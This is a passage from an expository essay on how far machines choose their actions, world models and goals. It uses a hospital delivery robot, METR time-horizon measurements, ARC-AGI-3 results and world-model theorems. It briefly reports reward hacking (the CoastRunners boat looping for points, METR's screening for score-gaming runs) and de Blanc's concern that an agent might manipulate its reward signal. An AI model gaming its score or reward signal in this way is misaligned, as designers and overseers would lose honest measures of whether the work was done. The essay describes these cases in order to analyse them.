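The transition probabilities are the world model *M*. The rewards, added up over the whole trip, are the objective *u*, and the actions determine which policies are in Π. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s how to solve such a problem one step at a time. Let V(*s*) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect to collect from state *s* onwards. Then

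V(*s*) = max over *a* of [ sum over *s′* of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × ( R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × V(*s′*) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation. It says that the value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the value of wherever that step leads, averaged over what might happen. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, though for a short trip it can be 1.

Suppose that the robot must now choose twice. From the pharmacy it can go to an east junction, which takes 2 minutes, or to a west junction, which takes 4. Each junction has two ways on to the ward:

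| Junction | Way to the ward | Minutes if clear | Minutes if blocked | Chance of a blockage | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | route A | 4 | 14 | 0.5 | 9 |
| East | route B | 8 | – | 0 | 8 |
| West | quiet corridor | 3 | 13 | 0.1 | 4 |
| West | service lift | 5 | – | 0 | 5 |

The reward for each step is minus the number of minutes it takes. Start at the end, with the junctions:

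V(east) = max(−9, −8) = −8

V(west) = max(−4, −5) = −4

Then go back to the pharmacy:

V(pharmacy) = max(−2 − 8, −4 − 4) = max(−10, −8) = −8

The robot should go west and take the quiet corridor, which gets it to the ward in 8 minutes on average. A robot that always took the shortest next leg would go east and average at least 10 minutes. The best policy also tells the robot to take route B from the east junction, although a robot that follows the policy never goes there.

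### Learning a policy

The robot needed the blockage probabilities for that calculation. A robot without them can learn from its own trips, for instance by Q-learning, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [ *r* + γ × max over *a′* of Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

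Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the robot's estimate for going east is −6, which is too optimistic. It goes east, which takes 2 minutes, and its best estimate at the east junction is −8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the new estimate is −6 + 0.5 × (−2 − 8 + 6) = −8. Another trip brings it to −9, and further trips bring it close to the true value, −10.

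After enough trips, the robot needs no map or search. In each place, it takes the action with the highest Q value. But if a builder closes the quiet corridor, the robot has to bump into the barrier a few times before it switches routes, whereas a planner with an updated map would do so at once.

An agent built on a language model also has a learned policy, though a far larger one. Its state is roughly the text so far, including the results of earlier steps, and its next action might be a search query or a command. It can also use its policy to search through possible actions by writing out a plan before it acts.

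If nobody changes a learned policy after training, the machine looks up its responses much as a thermostat does, but no engineer worked those responses out. The fairest grade for a learned policy that picks among listed actions is therefore "chosen from a given set", provided training counts as something the machine did.

### When to act, which action to take, and what to invent

A program that must sell 1,000 shares before the market closes can decide little except when to act. The hospital robot also has some choice over timing if its only deadline is noon and it can wait for the corridors to empty. Mathematically, a designer can treat timing as one more choice by adding "wait" to the list of actions. In practice, a machine that can start something by itself is very different from one that only responds when somebody asks.

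The Markov decision process describes a machine's freedom to choose from a list of actions better than it describes other kinds of freedom. The list can contain as few as two actions, such as entering one corridor or another.

A machine may also construct a new option by assembling actions that someone else supplied into a useful sequence. Ten basic actions allow 100,000 possible sequences of five, and no engineer has reviewed them all. A coding agent can go further by writing and running a program that does what none of its existing tools could do, which gives it another action to choose from afterwards.

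### Who supplies the options?

The set of actions open to an agent is its *action space*, and people usually determine most of it. A robot whose maker gave it wheels can't climb stairs. An AI agent's action space depends on its tools, which are the functions it can call to read or change things outside itself. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a suitable tool (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*).

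Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed the tools that developers have published for agents. Most large developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which are offered by small programs called MCP servers. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from public sites such as GitHub. After checking them, he kept 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model then sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

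About half the tools were for perception and 36% were for action. But action tools' share of downloads, which Stein used as a rough measure of use, rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end. The share for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools served occupations with medium stakes, though the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

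These figures describe what agents could do more than what they did, because they are based on downloads, and one download may lead to no tool calls or to thousands. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, and couldn't see private tools. Like Feng and colleagues, he treats autonomy as a matter of how someone configures the agent, which a count of tools can't show.

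Counting tools will probably become less useful as general-purpose tools spread. Stein acknowledges that a tool for clicking the mouse is a single entry on the list, but an agent with that tool can do much of what a person can do at a computer. He also found signs that agents help to write the tools. The share of new servers with detectable AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, though people may still have had the idea for most of those tools.

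### How long a task can an AI agent finish alone?

The best-known measurements of what AI agents can do without help come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "50% time horizon", the length of task that it should complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, as an indicator of difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

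Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how the measurement works. METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with instructions and a program to score the result. It paid professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and averaged the successful times. Then it ran each AI on the tasks repeatedly and fitted a curve for the probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

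log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

In this formula, α reflects how able the AI is (it is not the learning rate above), and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 4 and β = 1, the horizon would be 16 minutes. The same AI's 80% horizon would be about 6 minutes.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish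 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the earlier analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AIs. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

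An agent with a week-long horizon also can't necessarily replace a colleague for a week. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so they are more like work for a newly hired contractor than work for someone who knows the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tidiness of METR's tasks probably explains part of the gap.

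The November update included some less clearly defined tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

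None of these tests measures how much people let agents decide. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those who deploy agents restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. He also cites an Anthropic analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and its public programming interface. Anthropic found most agent activity in software engineering, with early experiments in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. This breakdown by field doesn't measure how many of the agents' steps a person approved.

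### Choosing what to investigate

Research is a harder test of action selection, because a researcher can carry out every experiment perfectly and still choose the wrong ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell better research proposals from worse ones. It scores each model by how often it agrees with experienced researchers on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before revising their own scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and about 50% for guessing.

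The benchmark uses only judgments that researchers reported strong confidence in, so it probably leaves out the hardest comparisons. It also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better. And a proposal gives a model no results to learn from, so the score shows little about how well the model would pick its next experiment after seeing the last one's results.

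### Serving the goal in a way nobody wanted

Action selection typically goes wrong when a machine chooses an action that serves the stated goal but not the intended one. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the program to win races, but they used the score as the reward.

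The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. The program still scored 20% more on average than human players.

The program's policy was a good one by the decision formula, since *u* was the score and the policy produced a high one. The designers' mistake was to use the score to stand for winning. A weaker program might never have found the lagoon, and the designers might have gone on believing that the score was a good measure. Better action selection can thus make a badly stated goal more harmful. METR searches the agents' runs in its tests for similar "reward hacks", in which an agent gets the score without doing the task, and people review the flagged runs before settling the final scores.

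### Does a long plan already contain goals?

A machine that selects actions over a long period arguably has to set goals too. Sifakis's chess robot chooses between strategies, and each strategy corresponds to a subgoal from a structured set. A coding agent that has to repair a program may decide to reproduce the fault first, which is a subgoal no user mentioned.

For goals that somebody has fully specified, the objection is mostly about terminology. The hospital robot heads for the west junction, so reaching the junction is a subgoal, but the junction's value of −4 comes entirely from the delivery times beyond it. If the quiet corridor were certain to be blocked and the service lift slowed to 10 minutes, V(west) would fall to −10 and the robot would go east instead. The Bellman equation works without a separate list of subgoals. A machine that adopts and drops subgoals in this way is still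 only selecting actions, unlike one that changes its final goal.

The objection is stronger when the goal is vague. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A measure of success is part of *u*. If the instructions don't specify one, the agent has to choose it before it can compare actions, so it makes a small decision about goals while selecting an action.

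## What does a machine decide when it chooses a model of the world?

A machine can make decisions about its world model, the *M* of the decision formula, on three scales. In *state estimation*, it uses a fixed model to work out the current state of the world. In *model selection*, it fits a model to data or chooses among supplied models. In *model invention*, it adds variables that none of the supplied models contained.

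Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it is applied to models of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators. The paper also notes that a world model doesn't have to capture everything about the environment. The hospital robot's model is little more than *p*, the probability of a blockage.

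### Estimating the present state

Suppose the hospital puts a camera at the entrance to route A. When something blocks the route, the camera raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time. When the route is clear, it raises a false alarm 20 per cent of the time. Before checking the camera, the robot puts the chance of a blockage at 0.3. If the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives

P(blocked | alarm) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

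This is above the threshold of 0.4, so the robot takes route B. If the camera gives no signal, the chance falls to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05, and the robot takes route A.

The robot has learned about this trip but not about the corridor in general, because the figures 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 stay the same. Sifakis's soccer robot likewise updates the players' positions but not the rules of the game. As a result, the robot can't detect when its model is wrong. If the camera breaks and never raises an alarm, the robot will put the chance of a blockage at 5 per cent on every trip, however many blockages it runs into.

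### Choosing between models

To correct its model, the robot needs a record of past trips. Suppose it has made 100 runs along route A:

| Time of run | Runs | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mealtimes | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Other times | 80 | 18 | 0.225 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |

An engineer has given the robot two candidate models. One has a single blockage rate for the whole day, and the other has separate rates for mealtimes and other times. The two-rate model is certain to fit the record at least as well, because it can always set both rates to the same value. A fair comparison therefore has to penalise the extra rate. A common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion:

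BIC = *k* × ln(*n*) − 2 × ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of adjustable rates in the model, *n* is the number of runs, and *L* is the probability of the whole record under the model with its best-fitting rates. Lower scores are better.

For the single-rate model, ln(*L*) = 30 ln 0.3 + 70 ln 0.7 ≈ −61.09, so

BIC = 4.61 + 122.17 ≈ 126.8.

For the two-rate model, ln(*L*) = 12 ln 0.6 + 8 ln 0.4 + 18 ln 0.225 + 62 ln 0.775 ≈ −56.11, so

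BIC = 9.21 + 112.23 ≈ 121.4.

The robot adopts the two-rate model. If the two models seemed equally likely beforehand, a gap of 5.3 means odds of roughly 14 to 1 in favour of the two-rate model.

With a single rate of 0.3, the robot always took route A, which averaged 7 minutes. The new model predicts that route A will average 10 minutes at mealtimes and 6.25 minutes otherwise, so the robot now takes route B at mealtimes. Its average trip over the whole day falls to 6.6 minutes.

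The amount of data matters too. With the same proportions but fewer than about 36 runs, the penalty would have outweighed the better fit, and the robot would have kept the single rate.

The robot's grade for its world model is still "chosen from a given set", because the engineer supplied both candidate models and the criterion, and arranged for the robot to record whether each run fell at a mealtime. BIC only compares the candidates with each other, so one of them would still get the better score even if the real cause of the blockages were laundry deliveries that sometimes coincide with lunch.

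### Inventing a variable

Now suppose the record contains only a clock reading for each run and nobody has mentioned meals. The robot could try dividing the day at different points, find that runs in certain periods go badly, and add a variable to its model for whether a run falls in one of those periods. A robot that tries thousands of divisions will probably find one that fits 100 runs by luck, so the penalty has to grow with the number of divisions it tries.

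*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a small program that carries out this sort of search without a neural network. AlexNot looks for short programs that compress a dataset well, meaning that the program and a list of its errors together take up little space. It searches by evolution, varying the more promising programs and keeping the best. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Another version rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. The ARC-AGI-2 score is low by current standards, but the models are readable, and nobody had listed them in advance.

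AlexNot constructs its models rather than only selecting them, because nobody had picked out those particular models beforehand. This test is more useful than asking whether the building blocks its designers chose already contain, in a sense, every program that anyone could assemble from them. By that second test, a novelist only selects from the possible strings of letters.

### Solomonoff's prior

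The objection does lead to an interesting limiting case. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out what an agent would do if it considered every computable model at once, so that there was nothing left to invent. Write the agent's observations so far as a string *x* of zeros and ones. Run every possible program on a fixed general-purpose computer, called the *reference machine*, and keep those whose output begins with *x*. Solomonoff's prior gives *x* the weight

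M(*x*) = sum over those programs *q* of 2^(−length of *q* in bits).

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next observation, the agent compares the total weight of the programs that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0.

This ensures that the list includes the right model, as long as a program can generate the environment's probabilities. In that case, the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities. If the shortest program for the true process has *K* bits, the expected squared errors in the predictions add up to at most 0.35 × *K*, even over an infinite sequence, so the total error is small when the environment is simple.

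No machine can compute the prior exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them. A machine can do the calculation for a small class of programs that are known to finish, but somebody again has to choose the class. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) does this, giving each program in its class a weight of 2^(−length) divided by 0.8208, so that the weights add up to 1. An 8-bit program gets slightly under half a per cent of the total weight.

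Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would still have to choose the reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose one language has a built-in word for "mealtime", so that the two-rate model takes 10 more bits than the single-rate model. In another language, the program has to define mealtimes from raw clock readings, and the two-rate model takes 60 more bits. The robot's 100 runs favour the two-rate model by about 7.2 bits. At that rate, the two-rate model overtakes the single-rate model after about 140 runs in the first language and about 840 in the second.

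Predictions based on any two reference machines will eventually agree, because each machine can simulate the other with a translation program of fixed length. But that program can be very long, and no machine is neutral. An agent that used Solomonoff's prior would be as free in its choice of model as any agent could be, but its designer would still influence its early beliefs by choosing the reference machine.

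### When the goal no longer fits the model

When an agent replaces the variables in its model, its goal may still be defined in terms of the old ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of states and things that a model contains. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal is defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined objects in its model. The objective *u* assigns numbers to states that the new model doesn't have, so the agent can't evaluate any plan.

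De Blanc proposed translating the goal. A mapping φ gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state that it might correspond to. The value of a new state is then the average value of those old states:

*u*_new(*s*) = sum over old states *t* of φ(*t* | *s*) × *u*_old(*t*)

The agent looks for the φ that brings the two models' predictions closest together after translation. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The outcome should be close to the new model's prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and used a simple search to make the total small.

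De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor it believes has four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs of the search. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, which he did not test.

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell from the left |
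|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The mapping works for de Blanc's goal, since the agent still goes to the right-hand end. The other goal is harder because the second cell in the old corridor was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor these are different cells, 2 and 3. The mapping sends the agent to cell 2, which is wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the right end, perhaps to stay near a door there. Neither model contains information about what the designer wanted.

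The same problem could matter in a hospital. Suppose the robot's new model splits "at the ward" into "at the ward with a nurse present" and "at the ward with nobody present". If the mapping translates both into the old "at the ward", the robot will treat them as equally good, although the staff probably wouldn't want medicines left unattended.

De Blanc presented his method as a first attempt. It is too slow for large models and covers only those with a finite number of states. He also considered defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff's prior, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejected the idea because designers care about the world, and an agent might manipulate the signal instead of improving the world.

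### Does a capable agent need a model?

A designer can try to avoid these decisions by giving the machine no explicit model. A thermostat has none, and neither does the robot that learns its routes by Q-learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal copy. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy already contains an accurate model of its environment, which an outsider can extract by observing the agent's choices.

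The theorem makes three sets of assumptions:

- **The environment** has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- **The agent** observes the state fully and doesn't choose its actions at random. It takes a goal as an input, so its policy can respond to different goals.
- **The agent is competent.** For every goal made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, including goals of the form "do this sequence or that one", its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

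Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The outsider's estimate of *P* is then off by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, take *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, so that the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect one. If it can handle goals with 11 subgoals, the error is at most 0.22. With 101 subgoals, it is at most 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals have enough subgoals. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one on goals with 1,001 subgoals, the error is still at most 0.065.

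The proof works much like offering people bets to find out what they believe. Suppose the outsider wants to know how likely the hospital robot is to meet a blockage when it enters route A. The robot gets a goal with two alternatives, and its first move commits it to one of them. After a left turn, it succeeds if it meets at most *r* blockages in its next 100 trips into route A, and after a right turn, it succeeds if it meets more than *r*. It can't influence the blockages, so it does best by picking the more likely alternative.

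The outsider repeats the question with different values of *r*. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect robot turns right for every *r* up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the probability is about 30 in 100. By asking similar questions about every state and action, the outsider can reconstruct the whole model. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the error bound.

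Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only has goals that its next action will achieve or fail to achieve, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot at two doors makes the same choice whether the doors are open 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 30 and 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's policy to put useful limits on the transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to the thermostat, because the thermostat has a narrow task and can't take other goals as input.

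They also tried the extraction on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. Still, as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the average error of the extracted model shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information when it plans. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random, provided that δ is below one half. Surprisingly, the extended result covers even an agent that gets the same observation in every state. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent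 can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be perfect without having a model of the underlying world. Many real instructions probably fall between these two kinds of goal.

### Good predictions without a coherent model

Experiments by Keyon Vafa and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The networks never saw a map. One network trained on shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it then produced between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Almost every turn it predicted was legal.

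But a high rate of legal predictions can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board.

They therefore ran two other tests. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, and it should distinguish between routes that lead to different situations. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the first test, and on the second it recovered only 20% of the continuations that should have told different situations apart. The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the routes produced by another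 network, trained on random drives. The map included impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist.

These faults had practical effects when the researchers replaced some of a network's chosen turns with random legal ones, as if roads were closed. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's trips were valid. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 8% with a 10% chance. The network trained on random drives, which had done better on both tests of coherence, still completed 97% of trips when half its turns were detours.

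The theorem and the taxi experiments are therefore compatible. The theorem implies that an agent without an accurate model must fail at some multi-step goals, and detours exposed such failures, which a passenger who took only ordinary trips might never notice.

The result depends partly on how probable the researchers decided a continuation must be to count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids this kind of cut-off by testing with adversarial sequences, chosen to expose errors. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that, for robots, getting the states and transitions right may matter more than predicting the right pixels.

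Vafa, Chang and colleagues later trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found was different for every sample of solar systems. For one sample, it depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass.

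*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with no information about which bins were next to each other. It therefore represented distance poorly, which made it hard to learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that it would learn to cope with small errors. It then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit and instead developed an internal representation of Newton's force.

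The engineers did not give the network the law of gravity, but their decisions about coordinates and memory largely determined whether it would arrive at Kepler's description or Newton's. Even a network that learns its own model starts with a bias towards some models, and people choose that bias, intentionally or not, much as they choose a reference machine.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

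The best-known current test of model-building is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It puts an agent into a series of turn-based games without telling it the rules or the aim. The agent has to explore, work out what its actions do, infer what counts as winning and then plan. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the games rely only on basic "core knowledge", so facts learned from the internet shouldn't help much.

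GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. That harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the second type of harness, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

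OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one setting that retains earlier reasoning and another that condenses long histories. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

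Astra's score is best credited to the model and its harness together. The harness let Astra keep what it had worked out, whereas an agent that forgets its reasoning after each move has to keep rebuilding its model of the game. But Astra still had to discover the rules of the games, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the harness supplied any of them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in crediting the harness with the result.

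ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This is model invention, graded "constructed" because nobody had given Astra the notation or a list of candidate rules. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested.

Smaller systems can do this too. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that the winning entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder's agent tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which it can consult after earlier moves have dropped out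 of its working memory. The test games don't change the network's weights, so everything the agent discovers about a game is in its files and working memory.

These games are much tidier than a hospital, because each has a definite set of rules to find and the agent can experiment without hurting anyone. ARC Prize also lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, by which it means identifying which future states to aim for when the game gives little feedback. The game's designer has already decided what counts as winning, so an agent that works this out has learned a fact about the game, and has decided more about its world model than about its final goal.

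## Can a machine set its own goals?

Many machines set goals for themselves in a limited sense. The hospital robot that heads for the west junction has adopted a subgoal that nobody gave it. It is much less clear whether a machine could decide what to pursue for its own sake. "Setting its own goals" covers several abilities, and the robot could have some without the others.

| Ability | What the hospital robot would do | What a person still supplies |
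|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given goals | picks between delivering medicines and collecting empty trays, the two jobs on its list | the list and the rule for choosing |
| Deriving a subgoal | heads for the west junction because that is the fastest way to the ward | the goal of delivering medicines |
| Generating a new goal | sets out to discover why one lift keeps stopping between floors, although this job is on no list | whatever makes a faulty lift worth investigating |
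| Revising a final goal | gives up deliveries and keeps patients company at night, for its own sake | disputed |

A new goal may still be a means to an old one. If the robot investigates the lift because a working lift speeds up deliveries, its final goal hasn't changed. The grade "constructed" is therefore ambiguous for goals, since a machine can construct its short-term goals while its final goal stays fixed. ISO/IEC's test of whether a system can modify its own goal is ambiguous in the same way.

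### Goals from motivations

Some researchers equate autonomy with goal-setting. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, divide the world into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object has features and can do certain things. It becomes an agent when it serves a goal, which may be somebody else's. Few other definitions of "agent" would include their example, a coffee cup, which is an agent while it stores someone's coffee and only an object when it sits unused on a table.

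The cup gets its goal from the coffee drinker. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno call these agents autonomous and trace their goals to *motivations*, which are desires or preferences that can lead an agent to form goals. Greed, for example, doesn't describe any state of the world, but it may lead an agent to form the goal of robbing a bank, if the agent's other motivations permit. The goal specifies what the agent has to do, and greed is its reason for doing it.

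Luck and d'Inverno also imagine a robot that fits tyres on a production line. It has three motivations: achievement, which means fitting tyres; hunger, which means keeping its power up; and self-preservation, which means avoiding breakdowns. It normally generates goals about fitting tyres, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its battery runs low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat. They count the robot as autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it.

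The 1995 paper did not explain how motivations produce goals. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, partly explains this by giving each motivation a strength, which may be constant or vary with circumstances. Hunger, for example, grows while an agent goes without food and shrinks when it eats.

Suppose the hospital robot's motivation to deliver has a constant strength of 0.6, and its hunger is 1 minus the charge in its battery. At 70 per cent charge, hunger is 0.3 and the robot delivers. At 30 per cent, hunger is 0.7 and the robot goes to its charger. Whoever chose 0.6 decided that the robot would switch at 40 per cent, even though nobody tells it when to recharge. With 0.8, it would keep working down to 20 per cent.

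In the decision formula, a motivation looks very much like the objective *u*. Someone motivated by greed ranks outcomes by how much money they bring, and robbing a bank is a means to a better-ranked outcome. So the tyre-fitting robot generates subgoals from final goals that its designer gave it, much as Sifakis's self-driving car does when its battery runs low. A robot that waits for someone to plug it in lacks this ability, but the phrase "generates its own goals" overstates it.

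Luck and colleagues distinguish generating goals from being independent. A robot that decides to recharge generates that goal itself, even if it depends on a nurse to connect the cable.

### Goals from surprises

Motivations can explain why a robot drops one familiar goal for another. *Goal reasoning* lets a machine form a new goal when something happens that its plan didn't allow for. The machine predicts the result of each step of its plan and compares the prediction with what it observes. If they differ, it looks for an explanation and forms a goal that deals with the cause. It then decides whether the new goal should replace the current one or wait.

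Suppose the hospital robot calls the lift, expecting it within a minute, and it hasn't come after five. An ordinary planner would keep the goal and look for another route. A robot with goal reasoning would also look for the cause of the delay. If the lift is busy, the delivery can wait. If the power has failed, the medicines in the pharmacy's refrigerator are getting warm, and warning the pharmacist may matter more than the delivery.

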